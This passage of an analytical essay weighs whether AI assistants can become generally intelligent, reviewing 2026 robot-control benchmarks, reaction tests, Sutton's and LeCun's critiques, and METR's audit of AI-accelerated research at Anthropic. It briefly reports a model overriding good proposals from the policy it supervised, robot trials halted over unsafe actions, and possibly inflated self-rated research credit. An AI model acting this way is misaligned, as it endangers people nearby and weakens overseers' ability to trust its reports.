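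He and colleagues set an even stricter task. The system had to correct a grammatical mistake 0.05 to 0.3 seconds after the wrong word, while the user was still talking. None of the seven systems, which this time included GPT-Live, did it even once. Most people would probably fail too, because just pressing a button after a beep takes about half of the time allowed, and that requires no thought about grammar.

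All of these interruptions depend on sound, but a pan fire may be silent at first. In May 2026, Thinking Machines tested whether models would speak up in response to something in a video. In one task, the user asks the model to count repetitions of an exercise aloud. In another, the model has to say "start" when a person begins a certain action and "stop" when they finish. GPT-Realtime-2 and the other commercial models in the comparison either stayed silent or gave wrong answers. Their harnesses triggered a reply only at the end of a spoken turn, so a change in the picture alone never prompted one. Google has since released Gemini 4 Live, which has a "proactive video" feature. Running the same tasks on it would show whether the feature works. To test whether it reacts soon enough to a fire, one could measure how long it takes to speak after the flames appear.

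## Testing an assistant in control of a robot

An assistant that notices a pan fire in time can warn people, but someone still has to put the lid on. An assistant controlling a robot arm might do that itself. It would have to find the lid in a camera image, guide the gripper to it, and correct the movement if the lid slipped. Controlling a robot therefore tests perception and reaction together. The score also depends on the connection between the model and the robot, which can affect it as much as the model does.

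### Ways to connect a model to a robot

The control interface is the level at which a model gives its commands. At the lowest level, the model sets the motor forces. The Unitree Go2, a robot dog, has 12 motorised joints, so each command consists of 12 numbers. The dog soon falls over unless new commands arrive many times a second.

The model can instead write a controller, a short program that calculates the forces. A common rule for one joint is

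*F* = *K*(*r* − *q*) − *D v*,

where *q* is the joint's current angle, *r* the angle it should have, *v* how fast it is turning, and *F* the turning force from the motor. The first term pulls the joint towards its target like a spring, and the second slows it down like a damper. The model chooses the targets and the constants *K* and *D*, and an ordinary computer then applies the rule as often as the robot needs. A model that takes a minute to write this program isn't too slow, because it has finished its work before the robot moves.

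Walking is easier if the robot already has a walking policy. In robotics, a policy is a program, usually a neural network, that turns what the robot senses into its next action. Engineers train the walking policy until it can keep the robot upright, so the model only has to send commands such as "forward" or "turn left".

For a robot arm, the ready-made policy is often a vision-language-action model (VLA) such as Octo. An assistant can supervise the VLA by accepting, changing or replacing each movement it proposes. Many studies with arms leave out the VLA and use a simpler interface, in which the assistant gives a position for the gripper and conventional software calculates the joint angles.

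The choice of interface can decide the result because the model has to do different work with each one. A model that sets motor forces has to be fast and get the physics right, while a model that steers a walking policy mainly has to know where the robot is and where it should go next. The same model can therefore be very bad at making a robot walk by setting motor forces and fairly good at getting it across a room by steering a walking policy.

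Butter-Bench, which Andon Labs published in 2025, tested earlier AI assistants on controlling a robot through an easy interface. The models gave high-level commands to a TurtleBot 4, a small wheeled robot, and their tasks were steps in bringing someone butter. The best model completed 40% of the tasks, while people averaged 95%. Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson concluded that "LLMs are not ready to be robots", according to DIGITIMES.

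### Anthropic's tests of July 2026

In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models from five companies on several robots and interfaces. Most of the robots were simulated. Anthropic published the study, so it was comparing its own models with its rivals'.

In the tests of balancing and walking with low-level control, the researchers stopped the simulator whenever a model was working on its next command. A legged robot needs roughly 83 commands a second, or one every 12 milliseconds. Without reasoning, the models managed 0.2 to 0.4 a second, so they were too slow by a factor of between

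83 ÷ 0.4 ≈ 210 and 83 ÷ 0.2 ≈ 420.

Reasoning makes the gap much wider. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 typically took 15 to 60 seconds per turn at a high reasoning setting, which is roughly 1,200 to 5,000 times too slow. The scores therefore show only how well the models might control a real robot dog if they were hundreds of times faster.

Speed isn't the only obstacle, since controlling the motors directly was very hard even with the clock stopped. Opus 4.6 could keep the dog balanced but couldn't make it stand up. No model could get the humanoid, a Unitree G1 with 29 joints, up from a collapsed position, although newer models were better at keeping it upright once it was standing.

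The models did much better when they wrote a controller. Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview each kept the dog balanced this way for nearly two seconds, which the researchers considered long enough to show stability. But when the dog started in random positions, sometimes on its back, Opus 4.6 never got it to stand.

A model could also train its own policy. It wrote the reward function, chose the network and had up to four hours for training. GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview produced the best policies for the legged robots. An assistant can therefore supply a fast controller without being fast itself, but it needs time to train the controller before the robot is used.

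Balancing exercises are common in textbooks, so the models might have memorized the answers. To check, Berman and colleagues invented TwinFlipper, a pinball game in which the player tries to keep the ball in the air. All the models did poorly when they controlled the flippers directly. When they wrote code, newer models did little better than older ones on the first attempt, but they improved much more on later attempts. They were learning from the consequences of their own actions, which Sutton says language models don't do. But this learning lasts only as long as the record of those attempts stays in the model's input.

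### Why the arm failed

The arm tests took place in simulated kitchens, with tasks such as putting a plate on the stove. The model sent movement commands to the gripper, then received new images and readings from the gripper's force sensors. Here the simulator kept running while the model computed its next command. The delay had little effect on the models' performance, because a bolted-down arm doesn't fall over and a plate stays on the counter.

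Each model made 200 attempts, and success rates ranged from 0% to 5.5%. Mythos Preview did best, with 11 successes. With so few successes, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 10%. Even when they failed, newer models usually got further, for example by touching or grasping the right object.

The researchers put a red X on the picture from the gripper's camera. The model could move this cursor and look up which object was at that point and how far away it was. On a set of ten tasks, the cursor raised Mythos Preview's success rate from 6% (3 of 50 attempts) to 32% (16 of 50). The model could evidently use a distance but had trouble getting one from the picture. Colour-coded depth maps also contain distances but hardly helped, perhaps because the model still had to find the relevant spot and interpret its colour.

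A compass had a similar effect on models that steered the robot dog. Adding the dog's heading in degrees improved results for every model and setting tested.

They also replaced the arm's images with written descriptions by Gemini 3.1. Older Claude models did better with the descriptions, so they were probably getting less information from the pictures than from Gemini's text. Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did slightly worse with the text, which suggests that they were using details in the pictures that the text left out. This counts against the view that language models can only use pictures by turning them into something like a caption. It also fits the rapid gains in picture tests.

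### Supervising other policies

Every assistant completed far more of the standard kitchen tasks when a VLA called MolmoAct proposed the movements than it had alone. But MolmoAct did even better without an assistant. Mythos Preview, the strongest model overall, did worse in this setup than Opus 4.5 and 4.6 because it overrode too many good proposals.

Supervision looks more useful on unfamiliar tasks. MolmoAct couldn't complete any of three tasks the researchers made up, but Mythos Preview solved a significant portion when supervising it. Each model had only 36 attempts, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* found the same trade-off in a later model.

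 In that 2026 study, GPT-6 Astra's help improved some results but caused failures on some tasks that the policy could solve alone.

For the robot dog, Berman and colleagues supplied a trained walking policy and set eleven simulated tasks in navigation and spatial reasoning. Mythos Preview had the best average score, 54 out of 100. In one task, the model had to plan a whole route from a map before the dog started moving. Mythos Preview did well on a simple L-shaped hallway after a single practice run. On a longer course, neither it nor Opus 4.7 finished, even after twenty practice runs.

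The researchers also let models steer a real Go2 around their office. Grok 4.1 Fast detected its target's reflection in a glass door and charged at the door until someone stopped the robot. Opus 4.6 detected a small bin ahead and classed it as out of the way, then walked the robot into the bin and dragged it for a couple of metres. No model completed a loop of the office corridors using vision alone, whatever harness or help it had. Some missed the opening to the next corridor, and others wrongly treated the turn into it as complete.

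This was an informal test with few attempts, but the failures are hard to blame on the interface, because the walking policy controlled the legs and the corridor did not change while the model was thinking. The critics have a good case here, at least against the models of early 2026.

Easier commands don't always help, however. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) reports tests of GPT-6 Astra on a real two-armed robot, carried out for the data company Toloka. When Astra worked from camera images and controlled the movements itself, it succeeded in 90% of attempts at a fairly hard object-selection test, compared with 30% for a conventional control program. When it had to choose from a menu of ready-made movements described in text, it succeeded in only 25% of attempts at an easier test. A menu helps only if it contains the right movement and the description makes clear when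 to use it.

### What changed in the autumn

GPT-6 Astra came out two months after Anthropic's report, and people soon connected it to robots. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how an OpenAI employee gave the model a cheap robot arm and some paintbrushes and had it copy a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. Its fifth attempt was remarkably good.

Results from repeated trials are more mixed. 虎嗅网's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) reports that Astra put a red block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. Placing the block allows an error of a few centimetres, while fitting the puzzle piece requires precision and control of contact forces. When Astra tried to control a four-legged robot's walking directly at 50 commands a second, the run lasted five seconds because the model was too slow.

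In *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026), Astra controlled a robot's movements in 42 tasks from a benchmark called RoboDojo, without a trained movement policy. It succeeded in 22.48% of attempts, ranking above all 40 public robot policies in the comparison. GPT-5.5 and a DeepSeek model did much worse with the same interface, so the difference in these results came from the models. Astra was still weak at precise and coordinated movements, and the researchers halted their trials on a real robot because of unsafe actions.

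The successor model improved quickly on real hardware. XDOF, a robotics infrastructure company, runs a test called Ember-0, in which a two-armed robot attempts 16 tasks 30 times each. QbitAI's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that the average success rate rose from 19.6% with GPT-6 Astra to 41.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra two months later. With 480 attempts in a full run, a rise this large is very unlikely to be luck. The new model also tied a knot and unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had done before. Earlier models had failed at the T-shirt in all 143 valid attempts.

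Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, ran two tests. In the first, AA-Robotics v0.1, released in October, models controlled a real robot arm and took about half an hour per task, nearly a hundred times as long as people. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes the second, AA-Robotics-Sim, which followed in November and uses a simulated G1, the kind of humanoid that no model could get to stand up in Anthropic's tests. Each model practised every task five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, and was then tested on ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details.

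GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra never failed at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus or fitting a part onto a cart, and every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation attempt. Those four tasks account for 40 of Astra's successes, and it succeeded in 21 of 60 attempts at the other six. The nine models together got only five dishes into the dishwasher in 90 attempts, and none got any laundry into the washing machine.

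### Noise, memory and the simulated arena

RoboColiseum, a simulation platform, shows which parts of a robot task give assistants the most trouble. Several people who built it also ran its October comparison. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics*, connected four assistants to it through one harness, in which the model chose targets for the gripper and received new pictures after each movement. They compared the results with those of dedicated robot policies on the platform's leaderboard. The scores below are percentages and include credit for partly finished tasks:

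| System | Following instructions | Spatial reasoning | Manipulation | Robustness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paimon (robot policy) | 89.6 | 67.9 | 66.1 | 86.5 | 77.5 |
| HiDream-O1-Embodied (robot policy) | 89.1 | 74.4 | 64.4 | 79.8 | 76.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96.6 | 82.5 | 46.7 | 79.3 | 76.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.4 | 78.3 | 45.9 | 80.4 | 76.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 95.5 | 77.7 | 40.0 | 70.4 | 70.9 |
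| DM0.5 (robot policy) | 84.4 | 61.5 | 63.7 | 73.4 | 70.8 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 85.9 | 69.4 | 38.8 | 73.4 | 66.9 |

The best assistants were better than the policies at working out what to do and where, but all four assistants were worse at pouring, scooping and similar tasks. Huang and colleagues attribute most of these failures to a limited understanding of how to handle particular objects. For example, assistants recognised a pot but held it badly, and did better when given a hint about how to grasp it. All four scored zero at stacking bowls, mainly because they used up their moves trying to grip the rims.

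The robustness tests repeated the instruction tasks under worse conditions. Scores fell most when images were noisy, the lens was partly covered or frames were missing. On a scale from 0 to 1, these image problems lowered GPT-6.1 Sol's score by 0.77, GPT-6 Astra's by 0.32, Gemini 4 Argon's by 0.26 and Claude Opus 5.5's by 0.20. Sol had been nearly perfect with clean images, so a high score in a simulator is weak evidence of how a model would do with a greasy camera above a stove. But the drops varied widely between models, so this fragility isn't a fixed property of language models.

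The researchers then removed parts of Astra's harness. 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports that Astra put a block into a box in all four layouts when it had its history of earlier actions, but in only two without it. In the other two, it picked up the block and then kept repeating the same failed attempt to place it. Four layouts are too few to be sure that the history helped. If it made no difference and two of the eight attempts failed by chance, both failures would be among the four attempts without history about 21% of the time.

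Berman and colleagues had found that most models did about as well when they lost much of their history but always kept the first ten turns and at least the last six. That finding seems to contradict this one, but both make sense if a model needs a record of what it has just tried and makes little use of what happened long before.

Removing the feedback on how far each movement had missed its target also made Astra slower. It needed 35.6 decisions per task instead of 16.7, and 58 minutes instead of 33. Its success rate fell from 90% to 80%, but the set of tasks was limited, so the drop may represent only a few attempts.

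All of this took place in a simulator. In *RoboColiseum*, Yin, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared simulator scores with scores from real robots for 22 pairings of a robot and a task, and found a correlation of 0.97. Tasks that are harder in the simulator are therefore usually harder in reality too. But the correlation would be the same if every real score were 20 points lower, so it doesn't show that the scores are equal.

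### Why the rankings conflict

RoboColiseum ranks two robot policies above every assistant. A month later, Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranked language models first and second, above every dedicated robot system. Playground offers to evaluate developers' robot models, and its Robot Intelligence Index combines results from many benchmarks.

The two rankings probably conflict mainly because they cover different models. Playground's leaders, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, came out in November, after Huang and colleagues had finished their comparison. The same two models also lead AA-Robotics-Sim.

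The ranking also depends on how much each skill counts. RoboColiseum's average weights its four groups of tasks equally, and only one of them, manipulation, is mainly about difficult movements. If manipulation counted for half, Claude Opus 5.5 would fall from 76.3 to 66.4, behind the policy DM0.5 at 68.4. Neither weighting is wrong, but the second would be more useful to a factory that needs parts inserted.

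Playground's index also measures something different, which is how often one system outscores another on the same benchmark. If *D* is the difference between two ratings, the odds in favour of the higher one are

10^(*D* ÷ 400) to 1.

GPT-6.2 Astra is about 800 points above π0, the leading robot policy of October 2024, so its odds of beating π0 are about 100 to 1. A system can lead a ranking while failing most of the time if its rivals fail more often, so these odds don't mean that GPT-6.2 Astra completes 100 times as many tasks, or even that it usually succeeds. On the hardest tasks in one test with real robots, the top language model fully finishes only one in ten.

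Playground calculates that the leader's odds against π0 have doubled every five weeks since September, and projects that at this pace the top system would finish nine in ten of those hardest tasks within a year. Three months of data is little basis for such a projection. The November releases of Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra added 281 points in eight days, enough on their own to multiply the odds by five. The projection would stay on course with two more releases like these, but not with two ordinary ones.

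It is also unclear why the newest models improved so much. In an earlier report on Claude and the robot dog, Anthropic wrote that the progress it had measured did not come from a concerted effort on robotics. Playground believes companies now train their models specifically for robots. GPT-6.2 Astra's rating is 382 points higher than its coding scores would predict, although Playground concedes that public results can't identify the cause. If Playground is right, the recent gains show that an assistant can learn to control robots with suitable training, but they are weaker evidence that this skill comes with general intelligence.

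### Robots with purpose-built models

The dedicated systems in these rankings are more like assistants than they sound. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) traces them to RT-2, which Google announced in July 2023. Google started with a language model that could also process images and trained it to produce robot actions directly. It divided the range of each part of a movement, such as left to right, into 256 steps and used a token for each step. RT-2 could then output a movement as a series of tokens, the same way an assistant outputs text.

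Later VLAs have moved further from this design. π0 combines a language-and-vision model of about 3 billion parameters with a smaller network that produces a series of movements at once. This lets it send up to 50 commands a second, which a large assistant can't do. Its training data also differs from an assistant's. A roboticist interviewed in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* explains that a person guides the robot through a task by remote control hundreds of times, and the model learns from the recordings. An assistant hasn't been trained on such recordings of, say, folding a shirt, unless its developer has added them.

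Google DeepMind's own robot models, Gemini Robotics, are also based on an assistant. Google built the first in 2025 on Gemini 2.0, the general model behind its assistant at the time. These systems therefore share an assistant's basic network and much of its early training, but add robot data and a faster way to produce movements. Designs like V-JEPA 2 are a clearer alternative to assistants.

OpenAI seems to expect the two lines of research to merge. Radar Digital's *OpenAI dissolves robotics team and redistributes researchers* (2026) reports that in November the company moved its robotics researchers into divisions that work on general models.

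### How to read a robot score

A score for "GPT-6 Astra on a robot" is hard to interpret without knowing the interface through which the model controlled the robot. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) lists five early studies of this model that together cover direct control, help from a VLA, learning from demonstrations, and a fixed set of actions. A model that fails when it has to set motor forces might still succeed at setting gripper positions, and success with a walking policy doesn't show that the model can balance the robot itself.

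It also matters whether the world keeps moving while the model decides what to do. Anthropic's scores for balancing come from a paused simulator, so they don't measure reaction time. Many tests with real robots are also turn-based in practice, because a block on a table stays put however long the model takes. A test of reactivity needs something that moves by itself, such as a ball rolling across a tray. None of the headline scores for arms or humanoids show whether a robot could cover a burning pan in time.

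Practice can raise or lower a score. The models in AA-Robotics-Sim had five rounds of practice per task, which is fair to a system that can take notes but makes the result hard to compare with a first attempt. In the RoboDojo experiments, showing Astra one demonstration from a different layout reduced its success. Tools need as much attention as practice, since the cursor alone multiplied Mythos Preview's success rate by five.

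Playground puts the cost of completing one of the hardest real-robot tasks at about $115 and the time at 30 minutes. The robot succeeds only once in ten attempts, so each attempt costs about $11.50 and takes three minutes, and most of the $115 goes to failures. Toropov's simpler tasks cost about $5 per attempt. Cheaper models would lower both the $115 and the $5, but more reliable models would substantially lower only the $115.

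Finally, a human score shows how hard the task is, but it depends on whether the person used their own hands or controlled the robot. In AA-Robotics, the assistant took half an hour and a person took twenty seconds or so, but people who use their own hands have better fingers and a sense of touch. The operators who record demonstrations for VLAs would be a better comparison, because they work through the robot's own cameras and grippers. If a skilled operator can load the dishwasher with the same robot in a minute, the hardware is good enough and the failure comes from the assistant.

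## Deciding whether a shortfall blocks the path

Even when a failure clearly comes from the assistant and not the robot, it blocks the path to general intelligence only if no development starting from assistants will supply the missing ability (premise 3). Engineers can try to train the ability into the model, attach a separate component that has it, or let the assistant build what it lacks. A critic defending premise 3 has to explain why none of these will work.

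### Training the ability into the model

The best argument for training is its recent record. A small language model learned to play fast games against a clock, and the leading assistants became much better at controlling robots within months. A skill learned this way is also part of the same network as the model's other knowledge, so an assistant that learns to spot flames can use what it already knows about oil and water.

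But somebody usually has to choose the skill and prepare the practice. Richard Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed, who founded Oak Lab to build agents that never stop learning, think this will always leave gaps. They argue in an interview with Sequoia Capital that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so no developer can teach a system everything in advance. They call this the "big world hypothesis". Javed's example is a drone that has to navigate by echoes, as a bat does. Human experts would have to work out what the drone's training data should look like before anyone could generate it artificially.

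The interviewer objected that some self-driving car companies train mostly in simulation. Javed replied that their engineers presumably had to keep correcting the simulator when it didn't match the road, and asked why the agent shouldn't make those corrections itself.

On this view, the most important ability to add is learning. An assistant can use what it reads during a conversation, but its parameters normally stay fixed while people use it. Updating the whole network after every new example would damage what it has already learned, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Javed believes the coding tool Cursor avoids this by collecting data from many users and updating its model in large batches. That is a form of continual learning, but it wouldn't let a cook teach one assistant that the left burner sticks.

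Sutton says forgetting is "totally curable". His remedy gives each parameter its own step size, which sets how far a new example can move it. Most parameters would barely move, so old knowledge would survive. The network would also keep getting new units with random settings, to replace the variety it gradually loses.

Javed said this could "absolutely" work for large language models, but that a developer would have to train a new model from scratch with the new algorithms. That is a big concession on premise 3, because it means today's trained networks may never be able to learn continually, even if language models in general can. The remedy is still a research plan, which Sutton hopes to have working well within a couple of years.

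### Attaching a fast component

A developer who can't make the model fast enough can add a faster system alongside it. Some voice assistants already work this way, passing hard questions to a slower model, as do robots with a trained walking policy. In the kitchen, a small network could check the stove ten times a second and cut the gas when it detects flames. The assistant would then have perhaps twenty seconds to work out what to tell the cook. Engineers can also test and replace each part separately, which is harder when the skills are inside one large network.

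The weak point is the division of work between the assistant and the fast part. The fast part must act alone when there is no time to consult the assistant, and the assistant must recognize when not to intervene. Claude Mythos Preview did badly at this when it supervised MolmoAct.

A fast part also handles only the kinds of situations it was built or trained for. If the cook lights brandy on purpose to flambé a pancake, the flame detector cuts the gas before the assistant, which may know what a flambé is, can interpret the picture. A critic can argue that adding one detector per emergency will never produce a system that reacts quickly to new situations, and I don't see an easy answer for a kitchen where unexpected things often happen. For many jobs, though, a few fast components might cover nearly everything urgent.

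### When an extended system is still the same path

People also combine fast and slow parts. When a cook touches a hot pan, a reflex through the spinal cord pulls the arm back before the cook feels pain. The cook then works out what to do about the burn. We still consider people generally intelligent, even though their brains are too slow to handle the reflex. So relying on another component for reflexes doesn't by itself stop an assistant from being generally intelligent.

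The comparison has limits. A cook carrying a hot dish past a toddler can hold on despite the pain, so the brain has some control over the reflex. People can also rebuild fast skills. Javed describes patients who lose proprioception, the internal sense of where the body is. At first they can't walk, but over two or three years they can relearn how by watching their feet.

An assistant with a ready-made walking policy would match this only if it could produce a new policy when a leg sensor broke. GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview trained policies for simulated legged robots, so some assistants may be getting close. Repairing a policy on a damaged real robot would be a harder test.

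A tester can check whether the language model is still central to such a system by replacing it with a weaker one and changing nothing else. If the system then fails in unfamiliar situations, its generality probably came from the language model. GPT-6 Astra passed a test like this in the RoboDojo comparison with GPT-5.5, whereas MolmoAct, with no assistant, did better on standard kitchen tasks.

This test judges a finished system, but whether a new design continues the path from assistants depends more on what it was developed from. A vision-language-action model begins as a language model and then learns from robot data, so it plausibly counts. An agent that learned everything from its own experience, and only later learned to read, would not count, even if people used it through a chat window.

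Javed's proposed model falls between these cases. It would need new parameters and new learning algorithms, but it could use the same text and chips. An investor in today's models might call that a different path. To someone forecasting AGI, it looks more like another generation of language models, because developers already sometimes train new ones from scratch.

### Letting the assistant build what it lacks

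An assistant that is too slow to balance a pole can write a controller that is fast enough. This works when the problem is understood well enough to program, or when the assistant can practise in a simulator. More ambitiously, assistants could do AI research until they work out how to add abilities that nobody yet knows how to build.

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate uses ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people supervised the work. If the models always overrate Claude by the same proportion, the 26% is too high but the growth is real. If they give more credit to newer versions because those write more confident reports, the growth is exaggerated too. Anthropic plans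 to let outside evaluators monitor such figures from inside the company.

One set of outsiders has already looked. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace. It tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. If that means 80% of the extra pace, AI alone raised the pace to

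1 + 0.8 × (2 − 1) = 1.8 times

what it had been. Ten years of progress at the old pace would then take about five and a half.

Claude's 26% share can't explain a gain that large. If people did the other 74% at their old speed, total output would be only 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35 times what people produced alone. The comparison is rough because research output and model improvement aren't the same thing, but it suggests that most of the benefit comes from helping people with work they still lead. According to Globaia, METR similarly found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, although researchers described "signs of life".

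METR's estimate is also uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Choosing what to try next is a large part of research, and Claude has improved at it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal experiment that tested Claude at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

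None of this shows that assistants can invent a machine with a cat's reactions. METR's evidence comes mostly from tasks with clear answers, while robotics researchers often have to wait for physical experiments to run. Still, the wait may be shorter than critics expect, since V-JEPA 2-AC needed only a few days' worth of robot video. Premise 3 holds only if AI research stalls before it reaches the missing ability, and METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year.

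### Sutton's case against starting from human text

Sutton would answer that the whole effort starts in the wrong place. In the 2025 interview with Patel, he adopts John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Predicting the next token isn't a goal in his sense, because the prediction doesn't change the world. A language model learns what a person would say in a situation, but an intelligent agent has to learn what will happen if it acts.

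Sutton argues that without a goal, there is also no right answer to learn from. An agent with the goal of making dinner can try something and find out whether it worked, but a model that only imitates text gets no such feedback while people are using it. Sutton therefore rejects the popular idea that imitation gives a model useful prior knowledge that experience can later improve. He says that knowledge can only be prior to something, and that a system with no standard of truth has nothing for its first beliefs to be about.

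His alternative has a standard method for learning from experience, called temporal difference learning. The agent keeps an estimate *V*(*s*) of how well things will turn out from its present situation *s*. After each step, it receives a reward *r*, which may be zero, and finds itself in a new situation *s*′. Leaving out any discount for delay, its error is

*δ* = *r* + *V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*).

Say the agent in the kitchen estimates the chance of a good dinner at 0.9. It turns the heat to full, the oil starts smoking, and its estimate drops to 0.5. With no reward yet, the error is 0 + 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4. The agent becomes less likely to turn the heat to full next time, even though nothing has burned. Sutton gives the example of a startup founder, who may wait ten years for a payout but can learn from every sign that it has become more or less likely.

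Sutton also appeals to history. In "The Bitter Lesson" (2019), he argued that methods that build in human knowledge eventually lose to methods that make better use of computing power. Language models use enormous computing power, but they also depend on what people have written, and he expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them.

Patel pressed Sutton on why a language model couldn't be the starting point for such a system. Sutton conceded that this isn't bad in principle, but said that in practice people who start with human knowledge get locked into it. Javed later gave Sequoia Capital a business version of the same argument. He said a new approach will perform worse before it performs better, and the big labs are too tied to their products to accept that.

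So Sutton's support for premise 3 is mainly a forecast about how researchers and companies will behave. It could easily be right, but it would fail if one large company funded both approaches, which is much easier than overturning a law of learning.

Sutton's claim about goals is also weaker now. Developers train assistants with rewards for finishing code and proofs, and Sutton accepted that a model can have the goal of finding a proof. He objected that mathematics is computation, while the consequences of actions in the world have to be learned. GPT-6 Astra's results on the ARC-AGI-3 games show that an assistant can learn from consequences too, although in a tiny world and without lasting changes to the network. Sutton's objection that assistants don't keep what they learn is stronger. A harness can save notes for them, but we wouldn't expect written notes alone to teach a person a skill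 such as juggling.

In a later commentary on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel compared human text to fossil fuels, which will run out but did not lead civilisation to a dead end. He expects language models to reach AGI first and then to build successors based on Sutton's vision. If so, Sutton would be right about the eventual design, and assistants would still have led to it.

### Brown's case for the current design

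Adam Brown, the Google physicist who debated LeCun, compared training with evolution, which produced eyes and brains from a simple rule. On this view, a language model's lack of a built-in module for planning or physics proves little, because useful modules can form during training.

As evidence for this, Brown pointed to models that solved Math Olympiad problems absent from their training data, The Decoder reports. He also cited studies of the circuits inside such models, which suggest that they develop their own pathways for mathematics. If models can do that for mathematics, a critic needs a specific reason why they can't do it for perception or control.

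One possible reason is that training rewards only what helps with the training task. Evolution produced quick animals because slow ones got eaten, but training a model to predict the next word doesn't penalize it for taking an extra minute. The small game-playing model learned to keep up only after researchers penalized slowness. Brown's argument is therefore stronger for new kinds of training than for training on more text.

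When people say that scaling works, it matters which of these they mean. Assistants have kept improving since the debate, but developers have also changed the training, the harnesses and the tools. The improvement supports Brown's confidence in the general design, but it doesn't show that size alone made the assistants better.

### What surveys of researchers asked

Critics often cite a March 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), in which 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. The question covered all current approaches, not just language models. It was about scaling them up, so someone could agree with the majority and still expect an assistant with a few new parts to reach AGI.

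AAAI (2025) had 475 respondents, about 20% of them students. Two-thirds gave a university as their main affiliation, and 19% worked in corporate research. If everyone answered this question, about 361 people were sceptical and 114 were not. Students can't account for the result, because even if all 95 of them were sceptics, so were 70% of the other respondents. But the 90 or so corporate researchers could all have been among the 114 who weren't sceptical, so the overall figure doesn't show what people who build these systems thought.

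Some people who build AI assistants are sceptical too. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and leads the development of Gemini, said at Davos in January 2026 that current systems were "nowhere near" AGI. Fortune (2026) reports that he and LeCun each argued there that language models are not a path to human-level intelligence.

The AAAI panel of 24 researchers also gave reasons, which are more useful than the percentage because anyone can check them against newer models. The Decoder lists weak long-term planning, no continual learning, no structured memory of past events, and gaps in causal reasoning and real-world interaction. Planning now looks much stronger, given how long coding agents can work alone, but continual learning is still largely missing.

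Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a newer survey favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Some may want this because they expect AGI soon, and others because they fear misuse of much weaker systems, so the result can't replace the 76%, even though that figure predates GPT-5. Somebody should ask the AAAI question again, with separate answers for scaling, new training and added parts.

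### What language models were never supposed to do

Earlier predictions give some idea of how much to trust new ones. In a 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, LeCun described pushing a table with an object on it. The object obviously moves with the table, but he believed that no text explained this and that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. Within about a year, chatbots were correctly answering that the object moves. They might have learned the example from discussions of the interview, but they could also handle new versions of it.

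In July 2025, LeCun made another claim that anyone can check. He said that language models use a fixed amount of computation for every response, according to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025). Computation is roughly fixed for each token, but the claim about responses was already wrong, because reasoning models could write more tokens for harder problems.

Gary Marcus was more careful. In 2022, he listed five things he expected AI would still be unable to do in 2029. One was to formalise mathematical proofs written in ordinary language. Claude Fable 5.2 has now done this for Fermat's Last Theorem, although Marcus asked for arbitrary proofs, which is a higher standard. Another was to cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, which no assistant is close to doing.

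LeCun's remark in the debate with Brown has also held up fairly well. He said that no robot could yet clear the dinner table or fill the dishwasher. A year later, the assistants in AA-Robotics-Sim still got hardly any dishes into the dishwasher.

These cases are famous, not a fair sample, and people most enjoy repeating the predictions that failed, but the pattern is still informative. Predictions that language models would never answer certain questions or solve certain written problems have done badly, while doubts about skilled physical work have lasted longer. Those doubts may also prove wrong, but a critic has better evidence for them than for the old claims about text.

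### Turning the disagreement into forecasts

Marcus's list was useful because it named abilities and a date. Before both sides can score a forecast, they also need to agree on a test and a limit on what can be added to the assistant. Without that limit, a defender can claim success by attaching a special device for each task, and a critic can dismiss any success as the work of the device.

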